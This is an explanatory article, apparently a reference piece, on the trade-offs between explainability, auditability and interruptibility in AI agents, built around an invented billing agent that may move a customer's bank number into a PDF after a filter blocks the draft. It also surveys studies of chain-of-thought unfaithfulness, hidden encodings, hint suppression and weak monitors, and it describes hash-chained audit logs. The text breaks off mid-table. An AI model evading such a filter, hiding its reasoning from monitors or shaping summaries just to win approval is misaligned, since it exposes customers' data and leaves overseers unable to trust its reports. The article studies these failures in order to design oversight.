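# Trade-offs among explainability, auditability and interruptibility in human-facing AI systems

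## What are explainability, auditability and interruptibility, and why are they asked for together?

Explainability, auditability and interruptibility are three properties that lawmakers, standards bodies and AI developers ask of systems that work for people or make decisions about them. An explainable system can give people understandable reasons for its outputs and actions; some guidelines call this legibility. An auditable system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an authorised person to reconstruct what it did and check it against rules. An interruptible system lets people pause, redirect, stop and, where possible, reverse its actions, and does not interfere when they do so. These demands apply most strongly to agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending email or editing files, as well as producing text.

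An invented case shows what each property involves. An energy company uses an agent to answer billing complaints, and a customer writes that she has paid the same bill twice. The agent reads her record, finds the duplicate payment and drafts an email that promises a refund and includes her full bank account number. The company's mail system blocks the draft because a rule forbids bank details in outgoing email. The agent changes something and retries, and the new version passes. The system then pauses and shows an employee an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow an action. The employee clicks "allow", and the email goes out.

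The retry causes most of the difficulty. The agent may have deleted the account number, which is the rule's purpose, or moved it into an attached PDF that the rule does not scan. In both cases the employee sees a polite email about a refund, with an attachment in the second.

Explainability here means that the employee can find out, before clicking, why there was a second draft and what changed in it. The customer may want a different explanation, such as why the refund is €84 and not €90. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and the employee can't tell from the screen whether it is.

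For auditability, the company needs an audit trail, which is a stored record of inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes. Nobody could reconstruct the retry from a line reading "email sent, approved 14:02". An auditor would want both drafts, the rule that blocked the first one, whatever the employee had on screen at 14:02, and some assurance that nobody has edited any of it since. A usable audit has other requirements too.

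The employee can interrupt the agent by refusing the prompt, sending the agent back for a third draft or ending the run, and there are also milder and harsher ways to stop it. The employee cannot take back the email once it reaches the customer's inbox, though the company could still cancel the refund. The email is therefore the irreversible part of the action, and the chance to interrupt it ends when it is sent.

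What people need depends on their role. The employee is the user, and needs to see the system's reasons and be able to stop it before and during the action. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and answers for its configuration. Its needs start earliest, because logging and a stop button have to be in place before an incident. It also needs a wider stop than the employee does, because if the PDF trick turns up in one email, the company will want to hold all of them. An auditor, from inside the company or from a regulator, arrives weeks later and works from the record. The customer, whose bank details are at stake, cannot see the prompt, stop the email or read the log, and can at most ask for reasons afterwards.

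### Why people ask for all three at once

If the employee has a working stop button but no explanation, the honest retry and the evasive one look much alike, so the employee can only stop every email or none. If the employee has an explanation but no stop button, they can read that the account number is now in the PDF but can't stop the email. If the employee has both but there is no record, this email may turn out fine, but a month later nobody at the company can establish whether the explanation was true, whether the prompt appeared, or whether the button worked when someone pressed it.

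In the 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI make part of this argument. They reason that the more users know about an agent's actions and internal reasoning, the more easily they can notice a problem and step in, either while the agent runs or later. They report no experiment testing this. They also warn that an agent asked afterwards to justify its actions will probably make up an explanation. If so, the quality of a later explanation depends on what was recorded at the time.

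The links are not all equally strong, though, because people can stop a system without understanding it. Shavit and colleagues themselves suggest automatic shutdowns when a risk indicator crosses some threshold, much as circuit breakers halt stock trading after a steep fall. The energy company could likewise freeze its agent after, say, ten blocked drafts in an hour, without needing an explanation. Stopping a system depends heavily on the explanation when a person has to judge a single doubtful case, like the retry, and hardly at all when a numerical threshold is enough.

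The three properties also differ in how much the company must rely on the model to provide them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, advise developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop and to use monitoring that does not depend on the agent's own reporting. A company can follow that advice for the stop button and the log, but it is harder to follow for reasons. The mail system can record that the second draft differs from the first, but the reasons for the change usually have to come from the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Shavit and colleagues noted in 2023 that models sometimes do not rely on that text.

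### How the grouping came about

An early source, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), places the three properties under different requirements. Of the seven requirements its expert group listed, transparency covers explainability, accountability covers auditability, and human agency and oversight covers the power to override a system. The guidelines do connect explainability with auditability. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, from a European research project, restates their transparency requirement: developers should document a system's data, processes and decisions, because such traceability "facilitates auditability as well as explainability". The same passage warns of a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, but it doesn't discuss stopping a system. It concerns systems that reach decisions, and a decision such as a loan refusal has already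 been made by the time anyone questions it.

AI agents take actions that users may need to stop. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked for the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Their paper recommends seven practices, including legibility and interruptibility but not auditability. It covers records under legibility, recommending a ledger of actions for the user to review as a lighter measure than approval because it does not slow the agent much. Actions that people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. By interruptibility, the paper mainly means the ability to turn an agent off, with a fallback prepared in advance. For example, an agent stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations should leave behind a script that tells the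 two invitees the meeting may not happen.

By July 2026 all three had separate entries among the ten principles in a report by Bengio and colleagues. The report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It places auditability (principle 3) under design and development, the stage at which developers settle what an agent will log, and interruptibility (8) and legibility (9) under operation. People can reconstruct the actions of an auditable agent and understand the actions of a legible one. Ten thousand lines of raw log could make the refund email auditable but leave it illegible to everyone in the billing department. Since 2023, interruptibility has expanded to include pausing, redirecting and reversing as well as turning the agent off. Shavit and colleagues already held that an agent should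 not be able to tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down, and that demand is unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues found versions of these demands in many places. The Chinese standards committee TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. Singapore's media regulator, the IMDA, wants kill switches to run where the agent cannot reach them, and Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key. The report is good evidence that regulators and companies on several continents ask for the same measures, but weaker evidence that the measures work. It relies on policies, research papers and developers' own documentation, and Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

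### What EU law requires, and from when

With the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) the European Union made legal duties of all three, though only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Bengio and colleagues match Article 12 to auditability, Article 14 to interruptibility, and Articles 13 and 86 to legibility. In outline:

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
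| 12 | Systems must allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime | Those who monitor the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | Deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | People who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it | Overseers, and through them everyone else | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
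| 86 | Deployers must explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | People whom the decision harms | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The articles now apply from December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place. Systems already in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

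Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it applies from the Act's general date, and the right to an explanation already exists on paper. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. It is therefore unclear how far a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The four articles probably would not apply to the energy company's agent, because answering a billing complaint is not an Annex III use. They probably would apply if the company let the same agent assess customers' creditworthiness and decide who may pay in instalments.

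### Three kinds of trade-off

People who report that two of these properties conflict may mean quite different things, and the difference decides what anyone can do about it.

Some conflicts exist in principle, so no budget can remove them. For example, an agent that an employee can stop at any moment may not finish its task. Pure cases are rarer than they seem. A fair test is to imagine unlimited staff and a separate version of every output for every reader, and see whether the conflict remains.

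More often the properties compete for time, money or attention. If the employee needs one minute to read an explanation and check a draft, and the agent writes 300 emails a day, the work takes five hours a day. The company can hire someone, show fewer prompts, or accept that the employee will skim. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user with many approvals to give has to make each one quickly and considers it less. Automatic checking costs money too. They estimate that if the same model both writes and checks the emails, the cost of running it may double, and it rises further if the checker writes out its own reasoning. Unlike conflicts in principle, these conflicts ease as checking takes less time and money.

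Different audiences' needs also conflict. The customer wants a two-sentence explanation, while the auditor wants every tool call. A log complete enough for the auditor contains bank details and internal rules that the customer, or someone posing as the customer, should not see. Bengio and colleagues pass on a warning from Google that logs become targets for attackers for much this reason. The 2019 experts' partial answer, which PANELFIT repeats, is to fit the explanation to the expertise of its reader, whether layperson, regulator or researcher. The company can usually do that by making two documents from one record, but somebody has to make sure the two agree.

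Discussions of these trade-offs can easily overlook interruptibility. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) collected ten interactions among six aspects of AI ethics (accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency). The six do not include interruptibility, or accountability, which they left out partly because it is hard to quantify. Two of their points still apply here. First, interactions can be positive or depend on circumstances. For example, training a model to withstand attacks tends to raise its accuracy when training data are scarce and lower it when they are plentiful. Second, explainability differs from transparency, although developers sometimes use the words interchangeably. The energy company could publish which model it uses and what data went into it and still be unable to tell the employee why the agent's second draft looks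 as it does.

### When the measurements conflict and the values do not

People usually judge whether two properties conflict by measuring them. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a trade-off between measured quantities need not be a trade-off between the values behind them. The argument is about prediction models and the supposed choice between accuracy and fairness or interpretability.

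The formal part is short. Let H be all the models a developer could train, and C the subset that counts as interpretable under some definition. Every model in C is also in H, so the best model in C cannot beat the best model in H:

lowest error in C ≥ lowest error in H

Requiring a model to be interpretable can reduce its accuracy, but doesn't always. If a model counts as accurate when its error is within a small margin of the best model's, then requiring interpretability sacrifices accuracy only when no accurate model is interpretable. For example, if the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, an interpretable model that gets 10.8% wrong still counts as accurate, so there is no trade-off. But if the best interpretable model gets 14% wrong, it is four points worse than the best model, and on the common reading society must choose between accuracy and understanding.

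Fazelpour thinks that reading is too hasty. The measured quantity may be a poor stand-in for what people care about. One health-care system used spending on patients to measure how much care they needed, which served Black patients especially badly because spending was a particularly unreliable guide to their needs. Measures of interpretability can have the same problem. In one study, people lost trust in predictions when they learned that these came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was meant to earn their trust. A model is also often only one part of a decision. A doctor who understands a slightly less accurate model, and knows when to overrule it, may do better with it than with the more accurate one. A later update can also raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse on the cases where its users had learned to rely on it.

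Fazelpour does not discuss agents, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to the refund email. Suppose the company measures oversight by the share of emails that an employee approves, and speed by minutes per email. These measures conflict because every approval prompt adds time. If the company then keeps the prompt only for drafts that a rule has blocked at least once, measured oversight falls from 100% to perhaps 5%. Actual oversight may well rise, because the employee has 15 emails a day to look at instead of 300 and a reason to look hard at each, but this would need to be tested.

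Fazelpour does not claim that conflicts between values disappear on a closer look, and concedes that the wider view often reveals new ones. The argument also implies that two measures can improve together while the values behind them diverge. For example, employees could rate the agent's explanations as clearer every month and approve emails faster even if the explanations were becoming more plausible and less faithful.

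## What makes an explanation of an AI system's decision a good one?

A good explanation answers the reader's question. A refused borrower, for example, usually wants to know what to change before applying again. An explanation can answer that question clearly and still be unfaithful to how the system reached its decision, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Developers commonly produce explanations in four ways. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned €300 more a month". A language model can write out its own reasons. An agent can also summarise its plan, before or after acting on it. Anyone who can run the model can check an attribution or a counterfactual by running it on changed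 inputs. Written reasons and plan summaries are harder to check, because they are generated text like the rest of the model's output.

### One refused loan and several true explanations

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and length of employment, and approves anyone who passes the threshold for either. One applicant fails both, so the model refuses her.

Many attribution tools, including the popular SHAP, build on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the inputs take the place of the members. The thing to divide is the gap between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a comparison case, the baseline. The share of input i is

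φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output when input i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could switch.

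Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let the baseline be an applicant who passes both thresholds:

| Inputs switched to the applicant's values | Income | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | passes | passes | 1 |
| Income | fails | passes | 1 |
| Employment | passes | fails | 1 |
| Both | fails | fails | 0 |

If income switches first, the output stays at 1, because the baseline's length of employment still passes. If income switches second, the output falls from 1 to 0. Income's share is the average change over these two possible orders, ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5. Employment's share is also −0.5 by the same steps, so the two shares add up to −1, the whole gap between approval and refusal.

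Two counterfactuals are also true, because the applicant would have got the loan if either her income or her length of employment had passed. A letter that gave only one would point her towards one remedy when she might have found the other easier. A lender that has to give just one reason can choose whichever it prefers.

Fixing either problem would get the applicant the loan, but she could easily read two equal shares as a sign that she must fix both. Under a stricter rule that approved only applicants who pass both thresholds, the output would fall when the first input switched, the second switch would change nothing, and each share would again be −0.5. The shares therefore don't show whether she needs one improvement or two. A counterfactual does, because a pay rise alone would get her the loan under the actual rule but not under the stricter one.

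The shares also depend on the baseline. Under the original rule, if the baseline applicant passes on income and fails on employment, income gets the full −1 and employment gets 0. Both calculations are valid, but the first compares the applicant with someone stronger on both counts, and the second with someone who has a better salary and an equally short time in the job. If a lender reports the shares without the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison was made.

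Real credit models have many more inputs. The number of sets to evaluate doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30, so SHAP usually approximates the scores. Another popular tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Such scores can be unstable. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT, then altered the data and checked whether the ranking of influential words stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, a simple logistic regression scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61.

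### Reasons and plans in the model's own words

A language model might read the loan file, refuse the applicant and write that her employment history is too short. Her employment history may have determined the decision, or the model may have given that reason only because it is the kind of thing refusal letters say.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or the exact wording may encode information that an ordinary reader would not notice, which researchers call steganography.

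Plan summaries have the same weakness. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications that did not determine what the agent did. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call, but someone shown every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the billing case, "remove the bank details and resend" describes the honest retry and the evasive one equally well.

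*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls a summary "cybernetic" if its only job is to secure approval, and "epistemic" if it improves the supervisor's understanding of what the agent did and why. The same sentence could be either, so its wording can't show which it is. It helps to have a process that lets the supervisor retrieve and check the reasoning behind an action. The paper adds that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor rather than the task.

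### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can yet read a model's internal computation directly as a process of reasoning. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

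The usual version plants a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of nearly 36,000 hinted runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought relied openly on the hint.

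In 69.7% of the influenced cases it did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
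| Data tags on the question give this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the favoured one always came first, influenced too few answers for comparison. The models disclosed rule-breaking hints more often than hints that exert social pressure. This pattern is unfavourable for human-facing systems, where a customer's insistence or an expert's opinion is a much more common influence than a stolen answer key.

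The disclosure rates depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Young also ran a second classifier, which accepted certain keywords as disclosure and passed only the remaining cases to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the first judge, presumably because a chain of thought can mention a professor without admitting that the answer rests on the professor's opinion. Young had no human labels to check either figure against. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, on which Young modelled the experiment, found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. A deployer therefore learns little from a single percentage without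 knowing which hint and judge produced it.

Young's comparison of chains of thought and final answers from the same runs matters more for users. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young reads this as suppression, though final answers are shorter and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, users who see only the final answer get less information about what may have influenced it.

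Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model defending the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, though still not entirely faithful.

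### Incomplete is not the same as unfaithful

In a hypothetical case, the lender's model approves an applicant who has a good income but has been in his job only a short time. An examiner then lowers his income in the application, and the model refuses him. The refusal letter gives his short employment as the reason. This reason is true, because longer employment would have got him the loan even with the lower income. But a hint test would mark the letter as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the lower income, which was the one thing that changed the decision.

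Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests because a short text cannot contain everything that influenced a large network, so an omission may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the influenced answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those same cases. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one. In another test, they made the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases to which they could apply the test.

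These results show that the written reasoning contributed to the answer, but not that a reader would learn the right reasons from it. A chain of thought could lead a model to the professor's answer through dubious chemistry and still pass both tests. Consistent with this, Zaman and Srivastava find that hints can influence answers partly through reasoning that never mentions them.

They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance is

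1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, the figure reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b and stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose at all for the data tags or for a hint that marked the favoured option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really compression.

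Reading more explanations raises the chance of seeing the hint mentioned without making the model any more open. If 10 of 100 explanations mention the hint, the chance of seeing it is 10% with one explanation and about 84% with sixteen drawn from the same 100. An auditor could perhaps draw sixteen explanations for an important case, but the employee at the billing desk reads one.

Zaman and Srivastava are still right that omitting a hint does not by itself prove an explanation false. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) builds on their argument, proposing that researchers measure and improve faithfulness instead of dismissing written reasoning because it falls short. For similar reasons, Davies and Bearman recommend planting cues to detect justifications made after the fact, altering the reasoning to detect text that only accompanies the computation, and paraphrasing it to detect hidden codes.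 If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning lowers performance, that performance depended partly on the exact wording. Their audit of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 found that no company reported the full set of tests.

### Readable reasoning, and less need for it

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured two observable properties of a chain of thought instead of its faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scored both from 0 to 4. To test this rater, they degraded good chains of thought by encoding them, translating them into invented languages or cutting out key steps, and the scores fell as they should.

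Five models from 2025 scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage, on hard problems they had solved. The rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the five, but a second rater, also from Google, gave similar results.

A chain of thought can score well on both measures and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached its answer by a different sound route. Emmons and colleagues limit that risk by using only hard problems, which they assume a model cannot solve without writing its reasoning down. Newer models weaken that assumption, and a high legibility score from 2025 is poor evidence about a model from late 2026. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning its reasoning text is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.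 OpenAI also found that the model can do far more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could, and that it is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible, and Anthropic has voiced similar concerns about its most powerful models. These are the companies' own evaluations, and their methods differ too much to rank the models.

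### Why agents need a different kind of explanation

A loan model turns one set of inputs into one output, but an agent goes through a chain of states, actions and observations, so the cause of a failure may lie many steps before the failure appears. For example, the billing agent might misread at step 3 which of a customer's two accounts a refund belongs to, and pay the wrong one at step 9. An attribution for step 9 would correctly point to the account number the agent was holding, but it would be of little use because it wouldn't explain how the agent got the wrong number.

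Chaduvula and colleagues examined this problem using agents' logs from two benchmarks, one with 50 airline customer-service tasks and the other with 33 web research tasks. A language model, GPT-5, read each log without knowing the outcome and marked whether the run broke any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the current state. In the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the clearest warning sign. It occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, and runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Faulty tool calls were more common in the successful runs, perhaps because agents often recover from them.

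They then reduced each airline run to its six yes-or-no marks, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and calculated SHAP scores for the regression. The scores ranked the six faults sensibly across all runs, with acting against the user's intent and losing track of the state at the top. The marked logs could show where a particular run went wrong, but the scores could not.

The general point is sound, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The SHAP scores explain the regression, not the agent, so they could hardly have identified a faulty step. Only 2 of the 33 web tasks succeeded, too few for any comparison. For the airline tasks, the paper reports 28 successes in one place, but its percentages fit 31. People did not check GPT-5's marks, and a fault that often accompanies failure may not have caused it.

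Their proposal doesn't depend on those numbers. They suggest that an explanation of an agent's run should come in a packet with the evidence behind it (the request, tool calls, results and changes of state) and some sign of its reliability, such as whether a replay gives the same result. Readers can then compare the agent's stated intentions with the log of its actions and spot mismatches. For the refund email, the packet would show "removed the bank details" next to an attachment that contains them.

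### Does oversight need faithful explanations?

Davies and Bearman hold that a readable chain of thought is useful only if it reflects the computation the model performed. Zhu, Lu and Ding (*AI and Ethics*, 2026) disagree, arguing that an explanation is good enough for meaningful oversight if it agrees with criteria set outside the system and with expert understanding, and that such an explanation is often preferable to an account of the model's internals. Part of their argument is that checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding one, so developers should design outputs to be easy to check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a middle position, treating legible reasoning as useful for oversight even when it is not entirely faithful.

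The loan example shows what each side gets right. Suppose the lender's policy is still to approve anyone who passes either threshold, but the model refuses everyone from certain postcodes. The applicant who fails both thresholds lives in one of them. Her letter gives insufficient income and employment as the reasons for refusal. Those reasons match the policy, a loan officer would agree with them, and the refusal is correct. The explanation meets the standard of Zhu and colleagues, and the officer seems to need nothing more for this one decision.

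The first letter described the lender's policy, not how the model decides, so when the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the model refuses her a second time. An unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to the system's later decisions, and it can conceal a factor that the lender should not be using. The lender could still discover the postcode effect without any explanation by comparing a few thousand decisions with the written policy, but only if the policy is precise enough to settle each case. Where a model weighs hundreds of inputs and no rule fixes the right answer for each applicant, the lender has much less to compare decisions with, and faithful reasons are more useful.

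Outside criteria also help only if the checker can apply them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models a piece of program code, another model's analysis of its security, the final answer and the correct answer. The jury's verdict exactly matched the human label in 42% of 59 test cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across the three models whose analyses it judged, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. It unanimously accepted one that claimed certain characters in the input would make the program write past the end of its memory. Two human reviewers rejected that analysis because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character, so the overflow cannot happen. Human experts did better overall, but they agreed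 with each other only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The same study complicates the case for insisting on faithfulness. Li and colleagues found some evidence that the security reasoning was connected to the model's internal computation: when they blocked an internal signal linked to finding a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they blocked random signals. The margin is narrow, and whatever faithfulness the reasoning had did not help the jury. In a second experiment, with planted hints, a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases, although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. A simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor may have gained nothing from the reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness does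 not establish that a monitor can do its job, and that a successful monitor does not establish faithfulness.

The employee doesn't need the agent's reasons to judge the refund email if they can open the attachment and check whether it contains the account number. It is harder to decide whether the agent should go on sending 300 emails a day, because that depends on whether it put the number in the PDF by accident or to get past the rule. To tell which, the employee would need either a faithful explanation of the agent's reasons or a record of many such retries.

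## What must be recorded before an AI system can be audited?

A company could log every retry its billing agent makes and still be unable to tell whether any of them broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict that will survive a challenge. It treats accountability as the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible. The paper's running example is an agent whose first email fails a policy check and whose second goes out with a person's approval, much like the refund email.

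### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues divide a verdict on any action into five parts: what the system did, in what circumstances, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. They attach a condition to each part and argue that an audit fails if any of the five is missing.

A log covers an action if it has any entry for it, but an auditor must be able to reconstruct the action, which takes more detail. Suppose that reconstructing a refund email takes five fields: recipient, text, attachment, time and the mail server's reply. A log that records only the recipient and the time covers the email but has 40% of the fields the auditor needs. It omits the attachment, which contains the account number.

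The record must also cover the whole run. If the company keeps the complete final email and its PDF but nothing about the blocked draft, the auditor sees a disclosure but can't tell that the rule had already stopped the agent once. Nian and colleagues find that agent tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate phases. They measure both the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the gaps, because a log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand. Gaps are also hard to notice, because a log with no block in it could mean either that the mail system blocked nothing or that nobody recorded the block. Recording the start and end of each phase might show which happened, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

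Auditors need to be able to check rules from the record. The energy company might require that when the mail system blocks a draft, a person approves the exact version sent instead. An auditor who applies this rule to an email should find that it complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable because the record lacks something the rule depends on.

Responsibility for an agent's action often involves several parties. Suppose the agent made the PDF with an outside supplier's tool that copies the customer's whole record into every attachment by default. Nobody tried to get round the rule, and the fault lies with the supplier or with whoever installed the tool without checking it. An auditor whose log names only the billing agent would probably blame the agent. The log therefore needs to identify each component and person involved, from the component that carried out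 the action back to the person who started the run.

Finally, the evidence has to be trustworthy, because the other four conditions are of little use without that. If an administrator can open the log and change "account number in PDF" to "account number deleted", an auditor can trust the record only as much as they trust the administrator. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four levels: none; append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash chaining; and digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

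A run counts as auditable only for a given set of rules, and only if its record meets the threshold the deployer sets for each measure. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set these thresholds.

### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about undecidable rules. Let F be the set of fields that a rule depends on, and let R(s) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log. To decide the rule, the auditor needs the relevant steps s₁ to sₙ to supply every field between them:

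F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

If a field in F appears in none of the R(s), it is not in their union, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable, no matter how many steps there are.

To check the energy company's rule for blocked drafts, an auditor needs four fields: the block, who approved the replacement, which version that person had on screen, and which version went out. If the company logged everything except the version on screen, then at 15 blocked drafts a day it would have more than 5,000 approvals after a year, and an auditor could not confirm for any of them that the employee approved the email the customer received. Storing the on-screen version with each approval would fix this only for future emails.

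Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what "depends on" means. It is more useful as a design check, in which the designer writes the rules first and then makes sure the log has a field for everything in them. Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. If the log shows that nobody approved an email, the auditor can declare a violation without knowing anything about versions. When a rule demands several things at once, as this one does, a missing field rules out a verdict of compliance but not always one of violation.

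The proposition covers only structural rules, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer takes judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave open how far a log could support it. No log has a field for whether the agent moved the account number into the PDF by accident or to get past the rule. The company could write a structural rule instead, for example that if a type of data caused a block, no part of a later version may include it. An auditor could check that if the log marks the types of data in both the text and the attachment.

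### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code of the entry before it:

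hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

The sign ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries for the refund email, with invented four-character codes in place of real 64-character ones. An administrator later altered entry 2.

| Entry | Original text | Stored code | Text after the alteration | Recalculated code |
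|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 Draft 1 blocked, bank details | 7c1e | same | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01 Draft 2, account number in PDF | a93f | 14:01 Draft 2, account number deleted | e410 |
| 3 | 14:02 Draft 2 approved and sent | 05d2 | same | 6b77 |

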